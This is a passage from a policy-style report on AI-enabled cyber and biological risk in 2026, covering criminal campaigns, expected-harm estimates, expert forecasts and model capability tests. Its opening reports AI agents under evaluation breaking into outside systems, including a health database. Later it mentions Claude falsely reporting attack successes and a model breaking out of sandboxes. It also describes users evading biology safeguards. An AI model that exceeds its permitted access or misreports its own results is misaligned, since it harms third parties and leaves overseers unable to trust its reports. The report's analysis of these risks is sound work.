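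The documented damage is unauthorized access. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the breach said that OpenAI's agent "wasn't trying to break things". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also got into other outside systems. The independent analysis is partial because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

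Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organisations during its own cyber evaluations. HuffPost Greece (2026), relaying Reuters, reported that an OpenAI agent under internal evaluation had also broken into a database of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files. It was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government network.

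These incidents are clearer evidence of the model's own contribution than any criminal case, because the model was the only attacker. They are less useful for judging what a criminal could do with a product on sale, since OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for its tests.

### Criminals and spies in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI agents did much of the work themselves, while people picked the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One operator was a French-speaking activist working alone, and two members of a separate group were undergraduates.

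Other organisations reported more attacks in the autumn. On 13 November the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warned that attackers with little expertise were using ARTEX. This free tool connects to outside AI models and turns a plain-language goal into an attack. Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026) reported that the Commission had detected an "AI-generated cyber campaign" in October. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (2026) describes an attack on a group of British schools in which criminals locked files to demand a ransom.

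| Attack | Human direction | Documented damage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying on Ukraine and other countries, probably by Russia | People chose targets and adjusted the AI's instructions | Hundreds of gigabytes of data, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority | Anthropic |
| Extortion by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group | People set general goals | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records | Anthropic |
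| Activist's campaign against European political organisations | One person ran the AI agents | About 140,000 records, some with people's political opinions | Anthropic |
| Break-ins at company websites | One person gave instructions | More than 100 companies breached | HuffPost Greece |
| Ransomware at British schools | A person probably chose each task | 37 machines locked and 40 financial files copied | Infosecurity Magazine |
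| ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions | People set the objective | Personal information of about 67,000 people stolen | FBI |
| European Commission | Attackers not publicly identified | Personnel systems reportedly disrupted for over 10 days | Martin |

Some of these figures make the damage sound worse than it was. Deere and SharkNinja were among the companies whose websites the lone hacker breached, but Deere found no sign that he had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja said he had affected only a secondary page with product manuals. The Commission itself took several services offline as a precaution, so its own response may have caused part of the disruption.

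The FBI also wrote that a compromise at a backup service had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that this figure counts the systems the attackers tried to sign in to, not those they breached. Amazon watched ARTEX agents on decoy computers but could not verify the agents' reports of what they had achieved elsewhere. In the 2025 campaign, Claude reported successes that had not happened, so investigators can't rely on an agent's own log of its victims.

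Recorded success rates depend heavily on how attacks are discovered. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the country's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. The website hacker's agents tried more than 1,200 sites and got into roughly 8%. A researcher could watch that campaign as it happened because the hacker had left his software exposed to the internet. Authorities usually learn of an attack after it has worked, so their records leave out many failures. Both kinds of record also miss careful attackers, especially those who run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no AI company can see their activity.

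Evidence that AI was involved is much easier to find than evidence that it made a difference. The 84% figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) could include attackers who only used a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note. ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before it had AI agents. The website campaign is stronger evidence that AI made a difference, because it cost so little. The researcher estimated that it used about $5,000 of computing, or some $50 for each company breached, and it is hard to see how one person could have hired people to probe 1,200 sites for that money. In India, AI-assisted attackers have also triggered unauthorized payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

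None of this required the most capable models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, only on the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The FBI found that cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were the most common on the ARTEX systems that attackers controlled. Criminals therefore caused real harm with models below OpenAI's Critical level.

### Has any incident been catastrophic?

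No publicly documented AI-enabled incident has reached the scale that developers or laws call catastrophic. None of the attacks in the table has a documented death or injury. The South Korean thefts would reach the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53 only if they cost about $15,000 per person affected.

The theft of millions of payment card records is harder to rule out on cost alone. Losses of $200 on each of five million cards, a hypothetical number, would total a billion dollars. Anthropic gives no estimate of the loss, and it is unclear how much would count as property damage under the law. No recorded case comes close to OpenAI's much higher threshold.

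The most serious claim about physical effects remains unproven. According to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Iran had used a Chinese model in cyberattacks that cut off refrigeration at French supermarkets. He offered no evidence of the model's role, and Chinese state media denied the claim.

### What Anthropic found in biology

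Anthropic's September report also contains five cases from biology. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm". Its safeguards had little effect on three of the five cases. Enikos.gr, relaying a *New York Times* analysis, summarized the cases differently, as blocked attempts by people who might have wanted to use pathogens as weapons.

In one case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus spread more easily. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator returned within days and began sending other companies' models the prompts that Claude would refuse.

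Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on a virus with pandemic potential. The filters confined this work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company believes gave limited, mostly clerical help. The plans and data suggested the research group probably had samples of the virus.

Anthropic's filters let Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The filters also barely hindered two other researchers who worked on toxins. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were experts studying molecules that could become either medicines or poisons.

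The users in these cases already had training and, in at least some cases, access to suitable laboratories, so they may have cleared the physical steps that hold back the novice chatbot users people usually worry about. But help with a grant application is far from a material contribution to an attack. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls, and explicitly not as evidence of an imminent threat. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told *The New York Times* that the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk was "relatively limited".

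Smaller criminal cases add little evidence. Phillips (2026), in *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*, reports an indictment for possessing ricin, which does not establish that anyone used AI. A lawsuit described in Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* alleges that a chatbot helped a woman plan to poison her husband with a plant. Prosecutors had already dropped the criminal case for lack of evidence. Even if the allegation is true, this would not be the kind of biological attack that developers' thresholds describe.

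### The few attacks to compare with

Biological attacks were already rare before AI. In 1993 the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but as far as investigators know, nobody fell ill. The group had money, trained scientists and time. In 1995 it killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent, a chemical weapon.

In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax in the United States, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a review by the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food, making 751 people ill but killing no one.

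If the FBI was right about Ivins, the two anthrax cases fit the view that specialist experience matters more than money. Aum was rich and failed, while one expert with access to a good laboratory killed people. But two cases are too few to show how often either kind of attacker would succeed, or how much a model would have helped Aum. None of the three attacks came near the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition, so forecasts of a biological catastrophe have to rely on something other than past attacks.

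### What an absence of attacks shows

Suppose that attacks like these three happen at random, at a rate of three in 40 years. The chance of seeing none in a given period is then:

P(no attack) = e^(−rate × time)

Anthropic first treated a model as possibly able to help novices in May 2025, 18 months before November 2026. At the old rate, the chance of no attack in 18 months is about 89%. It would be 80% if AI had doubled the rate, and 32% if AI had multiplied it by ten. The absence of an attack since May 2025 is therefore weak evidence against even a very large increase. It is weaker still if an attacker needs months to prepare, because attackers who started recently would not have struck yet.

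Low risk is still the simplest explanation for most of the absence of recorded cases. Few people want to carry out such an attack, and the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found that nearly all novices failed with or without AI. Safeguards may also have discouraged people who give up easily, but nobody can count them. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries. Safeguards at one company can't fully explain the absence, because a determined user can switch to a more permissive model, as the platform's operator did.

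Poor detection could also hide some attempts. Investigators of the Oregon outbreak first suspected food handlers and took about a year to establish that it was deliberate. Aum's failed release went unrecognized until after police arrested its members in 1995. Anthropic points out that a deliberate release of a virus that already circulates naturally would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak. An attack that killed thousands would be much harder to overlook, even if its cause stayed in dispute, so poor detection better explains why failures and small attacks might be missing from the record than why a catastrophe would be.

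The cyber record is also more up to date than the biological one. Bitdefender, the security firm that investigated the attack on the British schools, published its findings about six weeks after the attack ended, and Anthropic disclosed the 2025 espionage campaign two months after detecting it. No one outside Aum learned what the group had released in Tokyo until about two years later. An AI-assisted biological attempt that failed in 2026 might not become public until 2028, if it ever does.

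## Does the answer change when the size of the harm is counted?

A count of incidents treats a stolen password and an epidemic as one event each. To compare the two domains by the damage they might do, analysts calculate expected harm:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. In an example from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), ten ransomware groups each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $0.8 million of harm, for a total of about $102 million a year. The model also implies that each gang member brings in about $210,000 a year before costs, which is believable, so the inputs are at least not absurd.

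AI could increase any of the three terms, and the increases multiply. If it doubled all three, expected harm would rise eightfold.

"Expected" here means an average over many possible years, not a prediction for next year. An expected 1,000 deaths a year could mean 1,000 deaths every year or a million deaths once in a thousand years.

### An extra $68 billion a year from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to both domains but reach a number only for cyber. They start from an estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* divides this into about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in business losses and response spending, and $100 billion in extra spending on defence.

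The 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, partly because the researchers had to scale up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world. They left out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations, which are harder to measure. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but most cybercrime probably never reaches the FBI, so Anterola and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound.

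They then imagine that anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through an ordinary online service. For each of ten kinds of attack, they assume a number of extra attempts caused by AI and a success rate for those attempts. The table combines the ten kinds into five groups.

| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Harm per success | Assumed success rate of extra attempts | Added yearly harm |
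|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and simple malware | $120 billion | $10,000 to $20,000 | 12% | $26.4 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses, and ransomware at small firms | $140 billion | $250,000 to $550,000 | 20% to 30% | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $4 million | 60% | $18 billion |
| Attacks through unknown flaws or through suppliers | $60 billion | $50 million to $500 million | 1% | $0.24 billion |
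| Critical infrastructure and national-scale attacks | $30 billion | $3 billion to $10 billion | 0.1% to 0.2% | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

Common crime, in the first two rows, accounts for $49.65 billion of the added harm, and more capable attackers account for the other $18.25 billion.

The researchers assumed these inputs to illustrate the method. They chose the baseline figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so common crime's large share of the total is also an assumption. If the true baseline were at the low end of its interval, the added harm would be $13.6 billion, and at the high end it would be $135.8 billion.

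Most of the total also depends little on the model's measured hacking ability. Only the row for large companies uses a test result, the 6 complete attacks in 10 attempts on AISI's simulated network. A model that never finished that attack would still have a total of $49.9 billion. The 60% success rate is probably too high for real companies, because nobody defends the simulated network. Anterola and colleagues also multiply estimates from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* for each step of a ransomware attack on a smaller firm, and get 8.4%. Using that figure instead of 60% would cut the large-company row from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

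The calculation also understates the total because it counts only the extra attempts that AI causes and assumes that existing attackers get no better. If existing attackers in the first three rows matched the newcomers' success rates, the total would rise by $96.5 billion a year, based on the researchers' own figures. Criminals who already make a living from ransomware seem at least as likely as newcomers to use a good model.

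The $67.9 billion total leaves out any benefit that defenders get from using AI. Anterola and colleagues therefore recalculate it, assuming that defensive AI prevents part of the added common crime, the area where they think it is most mature.

| Share of added common crime that defenders prevent | Total added harm |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
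| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All | $18.25 billion |

They call $67.9 billion an upper bound because it leaves out the gains from defenders' use of AI. But it also leaves out improvement among existing attackers, which could be larger than everything in this table, so the figure may not be an upper bound.

Annual losses can also be large without any single catastrophe. The phishing figures imply about 1.9 million extra thefts averaging $10,000 each, for a total of $19.2 billion, but no single theft comes near California's threshold of a billion dollars from one incident. Anterola and colleagues use a billion dollars a year as a reference point and explicitly do not claim that any single attack would do that much damage.

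The calculation can at least be tested in principle, because $67.9 billion would be a rise of about 14% in global cybercrime. To detect such a rise, researchers would have to repeat the same victim surveys every year, because two independent estimates of the world total could each be wrong by several hundred billion dollars. They would then need to separate AI's effect from everything else that changed.

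### Why biology has no matching number

Anterola and colleagues set up the same formula for biology, with deaths and injuries in place of dollars, but do not fill it in. The lack of past attacks makes estimates of all three terms hard to check. Sophisticated attempts are so rare that N is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attack of this kind succeeds, and h is a hypothetical number of casualties.

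The best substitute is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some ability, and for scenarios with added safeguards.

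The median expert's estimate was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the exam on laboratory problems described earlier. The median superforecaster's estimate rose much less, from 0.38% to 0.7%.

In a more demanding scenario, AI gave non-experts practical help with laboratory work, attack planning and obtaining materials. The experts' median then rose to 2.3% and the superforecasters' to 3%, nearly eight times each group's starting figure. The two groups therefore disagreed much more about how much can be inferred from an exam score than about how dangerous practical help would be.

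Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Read literally, the condition for the median expert's 1.5% estimate has been met.

But someone who expected this result in the 2030s may have been picturing a model far more capable in every other way too. If a model passes an exam five years early, the exam may be easier for models than people thought, and passing it would then be weaker evidence of danger. Later results are consistent with this. Parry and colleagues found that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the randomized laboratory trial. The forecasters also predicted that if a future trial found that models multiplied novices' success by five, the chance of a large human-caused outbreak would only double.

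Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus, which is lower than the 1.5% for a good exam result, even though the first sounds much more dangerous. People may find it hard to keep such small probabilities consistent across many questions, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point deserve little weight. The experts did expect safeguards to help a lot, lowering the 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' protections and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

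### From a small probability to a number of deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates expected deaths, counting only epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. In its main scenario, AI in trials enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus in a laboratory and helps them write attack plans that specialists judge satisfactory.

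| Estimate for epidemics started by individuals or very small groups | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's yearly probability | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's 90% range | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Righetti's expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Reviewers' median probability | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Reviewers' median expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers were six subject specialists and five superforecasters. Righetti values the 12,000 added deaths at about $100 billion a year, using a figure from American cost-benefit analysis of roughly $8.75 million per life. GovAI's web summary, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, instead gives about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion, but the difference is negligible compared with the ranges of the estimates.

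The $68 billion cyber figure describes a model that existed in April 2026. The biological figure is higher, at $100 billion, but it doesn't show that biology leads because it describes a trial result that nobody has yet obtained. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models used different tasks from Righetti's, but its completion rates do not support a 10-point gain.

The biological figure also depends on how to count the very worst epidemics. Righetti found that most sources put the average size of a deadly epidemic at 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Combining these averages with the survey's rise of 1.2 percentage points gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

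| Assumed size of the epidemic | Added expected deaths a year | Value at $8.75 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths, the minimum in the survey | 1,200 | $10.5 billion |
| Average without the very largest epidemics | 4,800 to 13,200 | $42 billion to $116 billion |
| Average including them | 12,000 to 54,000 | $105 billion to $473 billion |

The illustrative $67.9 billion for cyber falls inside the middle range. Which harm is larger in dollars therefore depends on how likely one thinks the most extreme epidemics are, and on whether one accepts putting a price on a life at all. Measured in deaths, the biological harm is much larger on these figures, because the cyber total counts only financial losses and spending.

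Larger surveys do not necessarily help to put the two dangers in order. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts estimated a more than 10% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. But this category includes both biological weapons and hacking, so the estimate cannot show which of them worried the experts more.

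### How the less likely danger can be the larger one

The more likely attack can have the lower expected harm. In an invented example, there is a 50% chance each year of a cyberattack that kills 20 people and a 0.1% chance of a biological attack that kills a million.

| | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one in ten years | 99.9% | 1% |
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 1,000 |

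Cyberattacks are almost certain to kill people first, but the expected deaths from biology are 100 times higher. In about 99 of 100 such decades, cyberattacks would kill some people and biology would kill none. Someone who judged the two dangers only by the deaths in one of these decades would nearly always conclude, wrongly, that cyberattacks have the higher expected deaths.

The example deliberately understates the risk from cyberattacks by leaving out extreme outcomes. If there were a 2% chance each year of an attack on essential services that killed 50,000 people, cyberattacks would also reach 1,000 expected deaths a year, and they would still be much more likely to come first.

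### Could a cyberattack be as bad?

Some cyberattacks have already caused national crises. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that ransomware has halted health services and fuel pipelines, and that Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after an attack on its government. It also cites the International Monetary Fund's finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017.

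The calculation by Anterola and colleagues can hardly capture this kind of danger, because it assumes few extra attempts against critical infrastructure and a tiny chance of success for each. Even if newcomers did as well as existing attackers in the last two rows of the table, the added harm would rise only from about $0.25 billion to $3.6 billion. The average of $3 billion per successful infrastructure attack also gives little weight to an attack that does 50 times as much damage. The small number in the table is therefore poor evidence that AI-enabled infrastructure attacks are a small danger.

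In a July 2026 report in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series, Matthew van der Merwe concludes that a catastrophe on the power grid would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far.

The same could be said of biology, though. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would kill 20,000 times as many people as the anthrax letters of 2001. The better reason to take the biological extreme more seriously is that natural epidemics have killed millions, which shows that a pathogen can cause that many deaths once it spreads. It remains uncertain whether an attacker could start such an epidemic.

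Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, are the closest equivalent in cyber. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines worms that damage data. People who write such worms mainly lack attacks on widely used software that give extensive control of a machine and spread without anyone clicking on anything. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop these attacks, the added damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. That is less than the $18 billion for ransomware and data theft at large companies, but a worm could concentrate its damage in one event. Astra's Critical designation makes this scenario more relevant than it was a year earlier, although being able to break into browsers does not mean being able to write such a worm.

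### Can a guessed probability justify anything?

Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm can produce almost any answer. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all eight billion people gives 8,000 expected deaths a year. If the chance were one in a hundred million, the expected toll would be 80. No expert can reliably tell these two probabilities apart, so a policy based on the difference would have no sound basis.

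The estimates for biology are less extreme than this, since a 1% yearly chance adds up to almost 10% over a decade, but they are still guesses. Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths with AI help runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, a factor of about 250, while the range for the cost of cybercrime spans a factor of 10.

Biology leads in expected deaths even without epidemics that kill hundreds of millions. Counting each epidemic at the survey's minimum of 100,000 deaths still gives 1,200 added expected deaths a year, while no death from an AI-assisted cyberattack has been documented. But this lead depends on the experts being roughly right about the rise in probability. If they overestimated it a hundredfold, the 1,200 would become 12, and one bad attack on a hospital system could cause more deaths.

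Cyber has a similar problem, because a tiny percentage of an enormous total looks alarming. The essay *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year?* points out that if cybercrime costs over a trillion dollars a year, making attackers 1% more productive does more than $10 billion of harm. The same reasoning might imply that governments should ban ordinary improvements to software. On the $500 billion estimate, a 1% increase would still cost $5 billion.

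This is a good objection to using gross harm as a threshold, because better software also helps defenders and everyone else, but it is a weaker objection to estimating the harm, which we still need to know before weighing it against the benefits. It also makes a single annual figure such as $67.9 billion a poor trigger for safeguards, and Anterola and colleagues do not use it as one. Their proposed minimum threshold for cyber is that a model can complete the full attack on AISI's simulated network at all, and this does not depend on the dollar estimates.

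For biology, sceptics can instead question how many people would attempt an attack. Transformer observes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, and that many more people have advanced expertise than 25 years ago, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Perhaps very few people who are able to carry out an attack want to, in which case giving more people the ability would add little risk.

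That is a good reason to expect a low N, but Righetti's estimates are already low enough to fit the record. At his estimate of 0.15% a year, the chance of 25 years without such an epidemic is 96%. At 1.0%, his estimate with AI help, it would be 78%. Decades without such an epidemic would therefore be normal under either estimate, even though the higher one implies about seven times as many expected deaths.

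## How soon could biology follow?

SecureBio argued in August 2026 that AI's biological abilities will follow the same path as its cyber abilities. Its essay describes a possible "Bio Mythos" moment, when a model's biological abilities would catch governments as unprepared as Claude Mythos's hacking abilities did. SecureBio bases this prediction on a relationship between models' cyber and biological abilities. It expects the moment to be harder to recognise in biology, because models would probably become gradually more helpful with many parts of the work instead of crossing one clear line.

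By the rough measure of OpenAI's declarations, biology has already fallen behind cyber's timetable. OpenAI took about seven months to go from High to Critical in cyber, from February to September 2026. It had declared High in biology in July 2025, so at the same pace it would have declared Critical around February 2026. In November 2026, 16 months after declaring High, it still placed its newest models at that level. The distance between the two levels may be greater in biology, so SecureBio could still be right about where models are heading.

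### The Bio Capabilities Index

SecureBio's main evidence of progress is its Bio Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on several tests relevant to biological risk into one score. The abilities tested include troubleshooting laboratory work and writing code to run laboratory machines. Scores have risen clearly over successive generations of models. The essay doesn't give the weight of each test, so readers can't tell which abilities account for most of the rise.

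A combined score can rise while the hardest part of the work stays just as hard. Suppose an index is the average of three tests, and a model scores 80 on knowledge, 70 on planning and 10 on guiding someone through physical work, which gives an index of 53. If the first two scores rise to 95 and the third stays at 10, the index rises to 67. But every step of an attack has to work, so a person who was stuck at the physical step is still stuck. A reader commenting on SecureBio's essay asked how anyone could show that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. Showing this would take trials with people, and the one large trial used models from mid-2025.

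Refusals distort the index in the other direction. SecureBio counts them as wrong answers, which is why some newer models score below older ones from the same family. OpenAI counts them as correct in its own biological tests. If a model refuses 20% of the questions and answers three-quarters of the rest correctly, it scores 60% by SecureBio's method and 80% by OpenAI's. Both scores are valid, but people who compare the two organizations' charts could easily mistake this difference in scoring for evidence that one model is more dangerous than another.

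The correlation with cyber is also weaker evidence than it looks. Almost every test score rises from one generation of models to the next, so cyber and biology scores would rise together even if the two abilities had little in common. Comparing closely related models is more informative. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Biology-related work improved too. According to passages quoted by thezvi, graders thought teams in a research exercise would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra, however, clearly improved on its predecessor in cyber, but SecureBio's own tests found only mixed changes in biology.

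A strong correlation between hacking and biology scores would be good reason to expect the next model that is better at hacking to do better on biology tests too. But it would not show when models will gain a dangerous biological ability, because nobody knows which biology score corresponds to one.

### Robots in the laboratory

The main reason to expect a delay in biology would weaken if models came to control the physical work. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes the largest demonstration so far, in which GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, using the results to plan further experiments. Semafor reports that the experiments cut the cost of making a target protein by 40%.

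The impressive number of experiments shows how much work a laboratory can repeat, but not how many kinds of work it can do. Experts told Teran that "cloud labs", automated laboratories that customers use remotely, can run specific workflows but can't switch flexibly between the tasks a human researcher performs. GPT-5 also depended on a robotic laboratory that specialists had already built and stocked.

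Smaller systems have taken over other parts of the work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes three experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote the instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA correctly. Another system used language models and a two-armed robot to grow cells, with results comparable to manual work. In these cases, automation replaced some manual skill, but the systems still needed equipment, materials and people to set them up.

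An attacker who wanted to avoid laboratory work would therefore need either expensive machines or a company willing to do the work. The company's staff might recognise a dangerous order, and DNA suppliers may screen orders for the DNA required. This makes automation less useful to a lone novice than one might expect from the 36,000 experiments. It could be more useful to a well-funded group that can buy machines but can't recruit enough skilled people.

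Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has independently bought biological materials or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent. A bioengineering researcher writing in War on the Rocks argues that, for now, every conceivable route to releasing an AI-designed virus requires a trained technician, partly because laboratories have automated little of the work of growing cells.

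### Designing a genome

Biological design tools have made faster progress than robots. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two genome models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The models learn patterns in DNA somewhat as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs became working bacteriophages, and that this was the first time generative AI had helped compose a complete, functional genome.

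About 5% of the designs worked, according to War on the Rocks, so the team must have tested roughly 300. The team started from a small phage that biologists already knew, and turning the designs into viruses took a lot of manual work. Every working phage was at least 92% identical to an existing virus. The researchers had also removed viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, so the experiment did not test whether such a model could design a human virus.

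A low success rate is an obstacle, but it may not last. The bioengineer compares the phages with proteins designed to attach to a chosen target. In 2022, about one such design in a thousand worked with the best methods, and by 2025 about half did. If each design succeeds or fails independently, a researcher who wants a 95% chance of at least one success has to test about 3,000 designs at the 2022 rate, 59 at the phage experiment's 5% rate, and 5 at the 2025 rate. Better design tools can therefore reduce laboratory work even if each experiment takes as long as before.

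This is probably the most plausible way for software to ease the physical bottleneck soon. But software that gets better at designing proteins that bind to their targets won't necessarily get better at designing whole genomes, in which many parts have to work together. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites studies in which sequences from Evo 2 failed to preserve important features of natural genomes. Even a working virus would need several other properties to cause mass harm, and researchers can't test those as easily as they can check whether a phage kills bacteria in a dish.

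The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found no published study in which AI had designed a novel human pathogen and researchers had confirmed that it worked. However, a summary from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, included in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, states that AI "can already design novel biological threats". Both could be true if the Commission means only designs on a computer. The review's standard, which requires confirmation that a design works, is more useful for judging danger because most of the phage designs did not work.

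The bioengineer in War on the Rocks considers such specialised tools more important to biological design than the newest versions of Claude or GPT. Developers can also build them with far fewer resources. If that is right, the dangerous ability might first appear in a university's genome model, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds would not cover because they apply to the companies' own models. General-purpose models still matter because they can make specialised tools easier to use. Teran found that coding agents had already done this for computational biology, although safeguards often blocked legitimate researchers too.

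### Hard problems in computational biology

Anthropic tests its models on biological design with help from Dyno Therapeutics. In one test, the model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones that should score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored above their 75th percentile at design and their 90th percentile at prediction, where one of its eight attempts beat all 57 people.

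The comparison may underrate the model. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's tests, notes that people had up to three hours for the task, while the model was limited to one million tokens. It prices those tokens at $50 and a comparable researcher's time at $150 to $250 an hour. At those rates, two to three hours of work would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, though the review estimates a gap of 2 to 10 times. Models often improve with more computing, so a larger budget might have raised the score.

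In Dyno's second test, models predict which altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will assemble properly. Using only general knowledge, Mythos 5.1 did better than a specialised protein model used in a basic way. According to Teran, Claude Mythos Preview had earlier solved 30% of the problems that a panel of experts could not solve in a bioinformatics test.

These results are strong evidence that some analysis no longer requires a rare specialist, but weaker evidence about making a weapon, because a laboratory had already done the measurements behind both of Dyno's tests. The model didn't have to decide what was worth measuring, carry out an experiment or work out why an experiment had failed. Anthropic calls good performance on each test "necessary but insufficient" for the ability that test is meant to warn about.

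GPT-6 Astra passed none of OpenAI's four tests for the Critical level. This can't show that Anthropic's model is closer to a dangerous threshold than OpenAI's, because the companies used different tests and pass marks. Anthropic's pass marks for Dyno's tests depend on how well people or an existing tool perform, and a model can exceed them while remaining far below the ability needed for a novel weapon.

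### How near are models to CB-2?

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

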